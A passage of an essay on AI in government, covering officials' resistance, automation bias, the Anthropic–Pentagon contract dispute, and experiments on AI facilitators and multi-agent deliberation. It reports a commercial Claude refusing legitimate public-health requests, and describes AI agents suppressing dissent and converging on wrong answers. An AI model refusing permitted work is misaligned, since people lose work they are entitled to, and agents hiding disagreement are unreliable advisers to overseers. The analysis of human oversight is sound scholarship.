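*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a Lawfare paper by a group of legal scholars, applies the argument to the United States. American officials have several reasons to resist a bad order. The law protects those who refuse to break it, a later government may prosecute those who obey, and officials have moral and political commitments of their own. An AI system has none of these reasons by default, and the scholars expect its builders to optimise it for obedience.

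They also expect fewer leaks. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up, whereas a government will build its AI systems to keep secrets. One leak can be enough to expose an abuse, so it matters a great deal how many people know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an abuse takes 100 people and each independently has a 2 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 87 percent, but it falls to about 10 percent if AI cuts the number of people to 5. Stopping an abuse by refusing to take part usually takes more people than leaking it, because a government can replace one clerk who won't cooperate.

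But people do not decide independently when they are afraid. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) recounts how Zhao Gao, a chancellor of China's Qin dynasty, tested the court by presenting a deer and calling it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept silent, and some said it was a deer. Zhao later prosecuted those who had called it a deer, and after that everyone at court was terrified of him. An obedient AI would remove little protection from a government whose officials are already this frightened.

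### A president's preferences in every office

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the main limit on American presidents' control of the government has been practical. The executive branch has nearly 3 million employees, who can delay orders, misread them or not know what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen.

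Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work at the Justice Department, describes how AI could change this. Developers would train a model, which he calls "TrumpGPT", on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it could predict his preferences. Agencies would then use it to check that every memo, agenda and recommendation matched those preferences. A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could predict his view on everything else, from wetlands permits to organic food labels. Staff would keep it accurate by occasionally showing the president a few of its decisions and correcting it.

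If this worked, agencies would keep their formal role but seldom propose anything the president disliked. In Tsebelis's terms, the president's position would absorb theirs.

Actual uses of AI had been much more limited by the time of the lecture, in October 2025. In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees demands that included a return to the office, and offered them deferred resignation. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify the replies. It later asked employees what they had done that week and used AI to assess whether their work was critical to their agency's mission. Rozenshtein infers that the same technology could be used to search every email and memo for disloyalty. That is technically plausible, but his examples do not show that anyone had used AI to screen policy decisions for loyalty.

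A president who has never thought about organic labels has no preference for a model to predict, so the model would have to guess. Whoever trained it and chose which decisions to show the president would strongly influence that guess. "TrumpGPT" might therefore transfer power from civil servants to a few White House aides, with the president only nominally in charge.

Rozenshtein's concern about enforcement doesn't depend on such a prediction. Congress set some harsh penalties assuming that officials would focus on serious cases and ignore trivial ones. If an AI system identified every visa overstay and generated an enforcement action for each, the law would become much harsher without a vote in Congress. Most of the protection people would lose comes from officials who never openly refuse an order but decide that a case isn't worth pursuing or lack the time to enforce every rule.

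### Why an approval button is not enough

Governments often promise that a human will approve whatever an AI recommends. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Michael Livermore argues that this is insufficient because isolated workers who click "approve" provide "only formal human control". He thinks real resistance comes from institutions in which people argue with each other, talk back to their superiors and delay decisions they oppose.

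In the housing example, a caseworker might have to review 300 recommendations to stop payments each day, which gives her about 90 seconds for each. She rejects one because she notices that the two addresses are the same house, and then the next case appears on her screen. Twenty caseworkers in other towns do the same, and none of them knows about the others. If they shared an office, they might discover over lunch that the mismatches have a common cause, and a supervisor could take the problem to the ministry. A human reviews every decision in both arrangements, but the staff can challenge the rule itself only in the shared office.

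Livermore offers no evidence on how often offices correct mistakes this way. The hidden-profile experiments are also a reason for caution, since people in the same room often fail to share what only one of them knows. Still, they have no chance to share it if they never talk to each other.

Officials also need enough knowledge to see that something is wrong. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) argues that AI erodes this expertise. Employees who hand a task to a machine get less practice, and newcomers no longer learn it from the people they replace. As the AI performs better, the financial pressure to accept this loss grows, and fewer people remain who could notice the AI's mistakes.

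Their other main charge is that AI shortens decisions by removing the points at which people reflect or object. When software decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, a patient may learn that her costs have gone up but not what rule the insurer applied or whether it was justified. Employees who don't apply the rule themselves also have fewer chances to ask whether it is fair.

Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who refused to tell his superiors that the early-warning system had reported American missiles, which turned out to be a system error. They argue that AI has no reason to take such a risk, because it has nothing to lose and its objections carry no weight. Petrov's case is a good argument for keeping people who can doubt a machine. But we remember it because he was right, and an officer who ignored a real warning would have made a terrible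 mistake.

The claim that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions" goes much further than the evidence cited for it. One study cited on the loss of skills surveyed knowledge workers about their own effort and confidence, which cannot show that they became worse at their jobs. Whether staff lose skills also depends a lot on how an organisation uses the software. In Sweden's breast-screening trial, a radiologist still read every scan, so radiologists kept practising, though they did fewer readings overall. An agency whose staff only approve finished drafts is more likely to lose the skills it needs.

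### Failures that leaders never hear about

Leaders can also lose control to the systems that inform them. Niu distinguishes the right to decide from the capacity to govern, and argues that Chinese emperors often kept the right but lost the capacity. During the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs first carried military messages and later chose which reports reached the emperor first. Under the Ming, whoever drafted the emperor's decisions for his approval had similar influence. Today, search software can determine which documents a minister sees, and a language model can write the draft she signs. Approving a polished draft takes much less effort than going back to the original files.

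This can hide failures even if nobody intends it. Suppose the housing ministry uses an AI system to handle complaints. When a household complains that its payment has stopped, the system finds the address error and restores the money within an hour. The minister's reports show that the system resolves 99 percent of complaints the same day, so she never learns that the rule is wrong, and households that do not complain remain unpaid. In a slower office, complaints would pile up until somebody asked why there were so many.

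Niu looked for signs of this in ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. The study compared a United Nations index of online government services with the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported AI failures. When a country's index rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the database recorded any incident there the following year was about 10 percentage points lower. The index had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per person.

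The evidence is weak. The main estimate rests on 80 observations and is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A second version is significant but uses only six countries and 48 observations. The index also measures how well governments provide services online, which is little evidence of whether AI filters what their leaders read. Niu acknowledges that few recorded failures could mean that capable governments fix problems before they cause harm, and that the data cannot distinguish this from failures that stay hidden.

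Niu also cites Robodebt as a case in which automation hid the harm from the cabinet. This explains only part of what happened, because ministers kept the scheme going for years after the press reported its errors.

### When resistance is the problem

Officials' resistance can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. If voters elected a government that promised to restore the tenants' payments, caseworkers who opposed the policy could delay the paperwork, whereas an obedient AI would pay the tenants on the first day.

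The US Supreme Court has emphasised that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation. Rozenshtein points out that, on that logic, an AI that applied the president's preferences to every decision would be the height of democratic accountability. He rejects that conclusion and suggests that bureaucratic friction may be protecting Americans from tyranny. But he doesn't explain how to keep that protection without also protecting officials who obstruct a policy because they voted against it. The scholars writing in Lawfare accept that helping a president carry out his programme has significant benefits.

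Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that advanced AI could produce either an overpowering state or one that can no longer govern because private actors have outgrown it. If companies and criminals use AI while officials work without it, the officials' independence will not protect anyone for long.

One approach is to defend officials who refuse to break the law but not those who refuse to carry out lawful policies they dislike. This settles many cases, including a refusal to send unlawful debt notices. It is less helpful when nobody yet knows what a court will decide, or when a government has changed the law to permit abuse.

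Corruption is the clearest argument for taking discretion away from officials. An official who can refuse to sign a contract can demand a bribe for signing it. The Albanian government has announced that an AI avatar will select all its supplier contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. Livermore thinks this may be a defensible use of automation, because Albania has a recognised corruption problem and most procurement decisions look technical. But he worries that it could also weaken local officials, who use contracts to respond to their communities and build alliances that might challenge the ruling coalition.

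For a country with serious corruption, that tradeoff seems worthwhile if the system works, but the announcement alone doesn't show that it will. Somebody still has to write the selection criteria, and a person who could secretly change them could steer every contract in the country, whereas a corrupt official used to control only a few.

AI could also help Congress and the courts check the executive. The scholars in Lawfare ask whether it could help Congress draft laws faster, audit the executive's AI systems and respond to citizens' complaints. Legislators and judges would also have less reason to defer to agencies if they had comparable expertise. These are research questions, and the scholars expect the president to benefit more from AI by default, since he can give an order while members of Congress have to agree with each other.

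Individuals might benefit sooner. Most of the people Michigan's unemployment agency accused of fraud never appealed. Software that explained the notice and drafted an appeal could have helped many of them, if they saw the notice in time.

### Can an AI be the one who refuses?

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and clerks, it might also be able to refuse, as some of them have. Askell and Carlsmith make such refusal an aim for Anthropic's AI models in *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training. They want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether the process is fair and open, and whether courts, elections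 and the press can still hold the powerful to account.

The document also limits what Claude should do after refusing. Claude should generally raise concerns or decline to continue, and avoid more drastic action on its own. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a case in which Claude finds evidence of a huge fraud while working for a company. They advise caution because Claude may not know the whole situation, cannot always check the facts, and may be seeing evidence faked to provoke it. These are good reasons, but they mean that Claude would usually not replace a human who reports the fraud to a newspaper.

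Anthropic has the final say on questions of safety, through its official decision-making processes. The document does not fully cover some of Anthropic's specialised models, and the company warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it.

They also say that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on what the law requires. That independence could be valuable under a government that has rewritten the law to entrench itself, but it also allows a private company's product to refuse something an elected government can lawfully do.

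### The Pentagon dispute

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic went to court after a similar disagreement, though it concerned the company's contract terms, not refusals by the model. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

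On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

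The government argued that the president and the officials he appoints decide how the military fights, and that a company's terms of service should not override their decisions. On this view, a supplier that could forbid lawful operations would have power over national defence without having won an election. The government also said that Anthropic's public hostility meant it could not trust the company to protect the integrity of its models.

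Anthropic replied that it accepted the department's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also offered to help the department switch to another supplier. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

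The government had used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts disagreed about them. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. A week later a senior Pentagon official said the company was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

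On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

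Anthropic's victory in California did not give it a veto over military policy. The court said the department was free to choose another supplier. It also found that the two restrictions existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude.

A supplier cannot veto a government's request if the government can replace it. If five companies offered equally good models and each independently refused an abusive request 80 percent of the time, the chance that at least one would accept is 67 percent. A government can also run a model whose weights are public, which leaves no supplier able to refuse. Rozenshtein makes this point about Llama, which Meta could not have withdrawn even if it had objected to how the government used it.

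Even a government that depended on a single model would face only one veto point. Human clerks can refuse for different reasons, and a ruler has to persuade, frighten or replace enough of them, whereas copies of one model will tend to refuse or comply together, and the developer can change them all at once. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The company was right to remove those refusals because they obstructed legitimate work, but it could remove a justified refusal in the same way.

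## Can AI add useful disagreement to a group?

A refusal comes after someone has given the order. An AI system might do more good earlier, while people are still discussing a proposal, by drawing out unspoken doubts. Researchers have built systems that prompt quiet members, argue against the favourite option, or pass on an objection that a junior member is afraid to make.

### A facilitator that did not know the answer

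The most encouraging result comes from a hidden-profile experiment in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten ratings, in areas such as teaching and publications. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, with four to each rival's three. Everyone saw the same four ratings per candidate, and each member saw two more per candidate that the others did not. One member's information favoured the best candidate and the other two members' information favoured one rival each, so the groups started out divided.

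The members discussed the candidates by text for at least five minutes, then voted separately. A third of the groups had no AI help. In another third, an AI wrote to the whole group, and in the rest it wrote to each member privately. After each new message, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for a different candidate. If any score was above 70, the AI wrote the kind of message that scored highest. It had no information about the candidates' ratings except what members said in the chat.

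All three members voted for the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups without AI (32.6 percent) and in 26 of 46 groups with either kind of AI (56.5 percent). The improvement is somewhere between 7 and 41 percentage points, based on a rough calculation from these counts.

Some of this gain may reflect easier agreement. Groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, and their members sent almost 60 percent more messages agreeing on a choice. Two right votes and one wrong one counted as a failure, so an AI could have improved the score just by persuading the last member. When the AI wrote to the whole group, members shared more facts that only they knew about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. When the AI messaged members privately, the average was 1.9, not clearly different from 1.7, yet those groups chose just as well.

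The experiment also can't show that the AI's dissent helped, because Córdova and colleagues did not test the three kinds of message separately. Nearly every participant received a summary, while the argument for another candidate reached 56 percent of participants who got private messages and 76 percent of those who got shared ones. The instructions for summaries included a sample that counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, and that count determined the right answer, so a person taking careful notes might have helped as much. The shared AI's instructions also listed which member held which private categories, so it could work out whom to ask about each one. A housing ministry's AI would not know in advance that a regional officer has relevant information about plot numbers.

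A larger experiment found no improvement in decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. In a quarter of the groups, an older model, GPT-4o, sent a message every 90 seconds to encourage people to contribute and to keep track of the pros and cons. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of these groups, compared with 39 percent of groups without help. But only 23 percent of the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of groups without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human facilitators, who were participants with no special training, made no significant difference either.

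Alsobay and colleagues also calculated which city each group would have chosen by adding up the good and bad points its members mentioned. By that count, 63 percent of the groups with AI and 60 percent of those without help would have picked the best city. The facts that the AI drew out therefore rarely changed which city scored highest, and many groups did not choose the city that their facts favored.

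The two experiments differ in many ways. GPT-4o was a weaker model and did not argue for alternatives, and the merits of a city were harder to count than exceptional ratings. The most important difference may be the groups' starting positions. In the city task, everyone's information favoured the same wrong choice, whereas in the hiring task one member started with the right one. The same difference had a large effect in the pilot experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. An AI facilitator may be better at helping a group use the disagreement it already has than at creating new disagreement.

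Neither task resembles a political dispute. The hiring task had a right answer, the members earned a bonus for finding it together, and nobody suffered if the group rejected their first choice. When tenants and landlords disagree about rents, there may be no fact that would settle the matter. An AI that moves a group towards unanimity helps when the members want the same thing, but in a dispute over rents, the tenants might be the ones who give way.

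### Objecting to people with more power

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested an AI critic in groups where one member had reason to keep quiet. They formed 12 groups in South Korea, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received the last 5,000 won of a 20,000 won reward. The seniors' instructions favoured stable choices, while the junior's favoured ambitious ones. Each group did one task without AI and one in which an AI challenged the emerging consensus after every eight messages.

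When the AI took part, the juniors' average satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.08 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale, and the seniors' rose from 5.72 to 6.19. The juniors' sense that it was safe to speak rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but with only 12 juniors, that change is too small to distinguish from chance. One junior was glad to find that "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". One senior reported finding the AI a useful trigger at first but increasingly ignoring it. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment could not show whether decisions improved, and juniors who were satisfied with a decision may still have had their views rejected.

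That AI made up its own objections without being told what the junior thought. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version, not yet tested, that lets a junior send the AI an objection privately. The AI rewords it and presents it to the group as its own. When nobody has sent an objection, the AI invents one, so the seniors cannot be sure that any particular message came from the junior.

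This disguise protects the junior, but it also hides that someone sincerely holds the objection. Nemeth's experiments suggest that sincere dissent makes people think harder than assigned dissent does, and seniors who can't tell the two apart may ignore both. The source of an objection also matters in another way. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper on AI in public debate, cites experiments in which people thought a chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and one that disagreed was biased, although the two were equally slanted in opposite directions. The system also keeps the private messages in a database, and whoever controls it could find out who objected.

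### The Habermas Machine

An earlier and better-known system was designed to help groups agree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, working with Google DeepMind, published tests of the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thinks legitimate decisions come from reasoned discussion. Each participant first wrote an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might endorse and predicted how each member would rank them. Participants then criticised the leading draft, and the AI revised it.

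More than 5,700 people took part. They preferred the AI's statements to human-written ones, and their views moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues also reported that the successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

A group statement can mention a dissenting view without protecting the people who hold it. For example, a group might agree that "the government should stop payments when addresses don't match, while taking care not to harm rural households". That statement acknowledges the rural households' objection but overrides it. If a ministry treated it as a settled compromise, the households could find it harder to object later than if the group had reported a split.

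In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers objects more broadly that the designers made agreement the goal before anyone took part, because they counted convergence as success. They also had an AI generate the questions and then removed some to reduce the risk of offensive comments, so participants did not control what they discussed. Wichers cites the political scientist Nicolás Palomo Hernández, who argued that the machine gives too much weight to agreement, and the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra, who feared that people would examine a statement less critically if they thought the AI was neutral.

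Wichers then argues that no better design can solve this, because any AI system has to optimise for something. That seems too strong. A designer could ask the system for the best case for each side, without a joint statement. One of Wichers's own examples also suggests otherwise. Before Japan's lower house election in 2026, a new party called Team Mirai used a chatbot to explain its policies and collect voters' views. The chatbot received more than 38,000 questions, which helped the party notice a sizeable minority who doubted the other parties' popular promise to cut the consumption tax. Team Mirai sided with that minority and won 11 seats. The chatbot helped bring a neglected view into the election, and politicians then had to defend it in public.

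Enríquez and colleagues propose a general rule for such systems: "AI should reduce friction in accessing information, not in deliberative processing itself." AI can translate, summarise and ask questions, but it should not issue judgments or conclusions on people's behalf. They would let an AI find agreement among statements that people wrote themselves, but they see a risk in having it write the agreed statement.

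The rule is sensible but harder to apply than it sounds, because summarizing involves judging which views matter. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views. If one housing officer explains plot numbers in a consultation with 3,000 responses, a summary could leave out her explanation even if the AI issues no conclusion.

Another approach is to help people who lose a decision understand why others disagreed. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used an AI interviewer to record people's experiences of subjects such as the minimum wage. In an experiment with 181 people, some participants could explore a map of these interviews and listen to excerpts from people with different views. All participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the map considered the decisions more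 legitimate and showed more respect for the other side, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with it. Such a tool could help a minority live with a fair decision it opposed, but it could also make people more accepting of an unfair one.

### Can several AIs deliberate among themselves?

A government might have several AIs argue with no people in the discussion, then read the result. The argument would add something to a simple vote among the AIs only if they held different views and expressed them.

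So far, AI agents tend to agree with each other too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used records of 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao matched each human group with an AI group in which every agent started from one participant's original answer. Among the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, 51.1 percent of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2 percent for the AI groups in chat mode and 95.6 percent in reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but the one planned in advance showed a larger gap.

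The puzzle is famous, so Shao also tried a reworded version that the model was less likely to recognise. Reasoning-mode groups still agreed almost every time, but 74 percent of them agreed on a wrong answer, so a minister who took unanimity as a sign of accuracy would usually have been misled.

The two modes seem to reach agreement in different ways. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another on the original puzzle, full agreement in chat mode fell from 87 to 31 percent, so those agents had mostly been influencing each other. In reasoning mode it was still 91 percent. Those agents usually reached the same answer alone, presumably because they were copies of one model. When each copy was given a different person's opinion, only 17 percent of final answers in reasoning mode kept that starting view. Many of the starting views were wrong, so dropping them was often sensible, but an agent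 that does so is an unreliable advocate and a poor substitute for the person it represents.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, worked out when a few agents with the right answer can win over the rest. Three quantities matter in their model:

- *c* is the share of disagreements in which an agent states the majority's answer instead of its own.
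- *a* is the chance that an agent which has done this then adopts the majority's answer.
- *γ* is how often open dissent moves agents to the right answer, minus how often it moves them away from it.

While the correct minority is small, each round of discussion multiplies its size by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The minority grows only if *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. When agents hide 30 percent of their disagreements, the minority grows by 27 percent a round. When they hide 80 percent, it shrinks by 28 percent a round and eventually disappears.

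Tests with nine language models broadly fitted this account. Agents hid fewer disagreements when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. The further a team was above its threshold, the less it gained from discussion, a pattern that was clear on three of four sets of tasks. Switching off reasoning increased the gain, because agents in reasoning mode adopted the majority's answer more readily. They also tended to share evidence that supported their own answer. But forcing agents to state every disagreement increased the gain for only one of the four models Mansuri and colleagues tried. The other three were already giving the same answers in public as in private.

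Rules for handling evidence may help more than debate. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, gave groups of AI agents puzzles whose 16 clues were divided among the members. Software checked each agent's report against the clue it had seen and put the confirmed clues in one table. With all the clues in the table, a small model solved every puzzle, a success rate 58 percentage points higher than that of a much larger model without a table. When many clues were missing because of how they had been divided, the small model solved only 26 percent. In another test, several reports repeated the same misleading clue. Voting and free debate tended to preserve the mistake, while checking reports against the original records removed it.

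Han found that such rules lose their advantage when nobody can check the reports, or when a stronger model can do the same work directly. Stronger models will therefore make some of these procedures unnecessary, but they still can't use information that nobody has given them.

Other designers require the AIs to record their dissent. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes a system of four copies of one Google model. One defines the problem, one suggests options, one challenges them and one combines the results. They exchange labelled moves such as "propose" and "challenge". Every session ended with a decision, the remaining objections and the conditions for reopening the question, and 98 percent also produced a minority report. Another AI gave each of the system's answers to 45 tasks a score out of 10.

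| | One model | Four models, free debate | Four models, structured deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per task | 3,809 | 9,458 | 237,565 |
| Overall quality | 8.84 | 7.75 | 8.24 |
| Quality on hidden-profile tasks | 9.25 | 9.03 | 9.56 |
| Quality on routine tasks | 7.88 | 8.58 | 5.39 |
| Objections raised per task | 7.3 | 1.1 | 3.8 |

Structured deliberation used about 62 times as many tokens as a single model and scored lower overall. It did better only on hidden-profile tasks, and there were just five of those. The last row shows that the single model raised almost twice as many objections as the four agents with assigned roles, which counts against the idea that more agents produce more dissent. The minority reports may still be useful to a court or an auditor who wants to know what the AIs considered. But Prakash designed the procedure to produce them, so their number doesn't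 measure how much the agents disagreed.

### When is the disagreement real?

An AI's objection is a useful warning if the AI objects more often to bad proposals than to good ones. If it objects to 60 percent of bad proposals and 20 percent of good ones, an objection triples the odds that a proposal is bad. A critic that speaks after every eight messages objects to good and bad proposals alike, so a minister learns nothing from the fact that it objected. A minority report that appears 98 percent of the time has almost the same problem. The arguments in either may still be right, or may prompt someone in the room to speak, but the minister has to judge them without knowing whether anyone was actually worried.

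AI adds real disagreement when it brings the group something it lacked, such as a junior member's private objection, a doubt shared by thousands of voters, or a record that contradicts the proposal. A different system that has examined the evidence independently can also do this, if it sometimes reaches a different conclusion. An AI is imitating disagreement when it writes the opposing case only because it was instructed to, using the file everyone has read. This can still help a group that would otherwise hear no objection, as human devil's advocates sometimes do.

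In the housing ministry, an AI critic might write that some mismatched addresses could have innocent explanations. The minister could agree and go ahead anyway, because she wouldn't know how many. If the AI instead asked each regional office to check 20 mismatches by hand, it would probably reach the officer who knows about plot numbers. That officer could show that most of the mismatches in her region are the same house recorded twice. This would help tenants whom the minister was about to harm by mistake. It would do much less for tenants whose payments the minister wants to cut to save money, since she could hear their full objection and still overrule it.

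## Which safeguards keep the checks that matter?

A rule that depends only on whether a person took part in a decision applies equally to a housing officer who checks the addresses herself and one who approves a queue of AI recommendations.

### Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Many laws and guidelines rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 relied on officials' freedom to overrule the software, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green found little evidence that people could provide the protection these policies assumed. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges did overrule their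 software, but often to detain people it had recommended releasing. Green also warned that human approval can make a faulty algorithm look safe and shift the blame for its mistakes to the person who approved its output.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the AI wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the sources at random, but they suggest that a convincing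 citation can lead a reviewer to abandon a correct answer.

Training does not eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Physicians who received ordinary ChatGPT advice scored 84.9 percent, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3 percent. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

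Reviewers seem to be worse at catching discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some got advice from an AI that took applicants' gender and nationality into account, with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These participants were as likely to follow the advice as others were to follow an AI that ignored both traits. Participants often overruled both systems, so simple obedience does not explain the result.

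In an American experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), people screening job applications without AI chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time.

Other results are more encouraging. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6 percent of observations, although the same paper introduces the model being tested. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that supervising cardiologists usually spotted the AI's fabrications and made fewer errors overall with its help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI that helps people check the paperwork in debt cases, where a court may rule against someone who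 never responded. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over a quarter less time on each requirement. They also made 48 percent fewer errors about the debtor's address.

Reviewers of debt cases may have done well because they could compare the AI's answer with a document, whereas the recruiters had no document that would show whether an applicant deserved the job. But these experiments may not reflect ordinary office work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. Half the cases in the Pakistani treatment group contained errors, and an official who sees one error in a thousand files may be much less alert.

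### What European law requires

The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and law enforcement, to be designed so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and reverse their output, and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The Pakistani trial suggests that awareness is weak protection by itself. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the agency using the system sets caseworkers' daily workload.

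The act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person's face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system.

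Suppose each verifier wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 4 percent, or 40 of every 1,000 false matches. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the figure rises to 136. Their errors are likely to be highly correlated if both people compare the same two photographs, because the software selected the pair for its resemblance. The second person would add more by checking something else, such as whether the suspect was in another city that day.

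The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could make sense in an urgent search for a missing child. But a false match in these areas can also lead to an arrest, as it did in a Detroit case that Green describes. A broad exception would therefore remove the check where people need it most. According to the National Law Review, an amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including this rule, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

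Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception applies, they can generally contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Green objects that an agency might avoid the article by adding a superficial human step, although the UK's data protection regulator has said that rubber-stamping a decision is not enough. He also objects that people must request a review after the harm has begun, and that many lack the knowledge or means to request one.

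The two laws have different weaknesses. Oversight under the AI Act can protect someone who would never complain, but the reviewer may see only what the AI saw. A person who contests a decision can supply a fact missing from the file, but many people never do, as in Michigan. An agency could reduce both problems by asking people for their side before it decides.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

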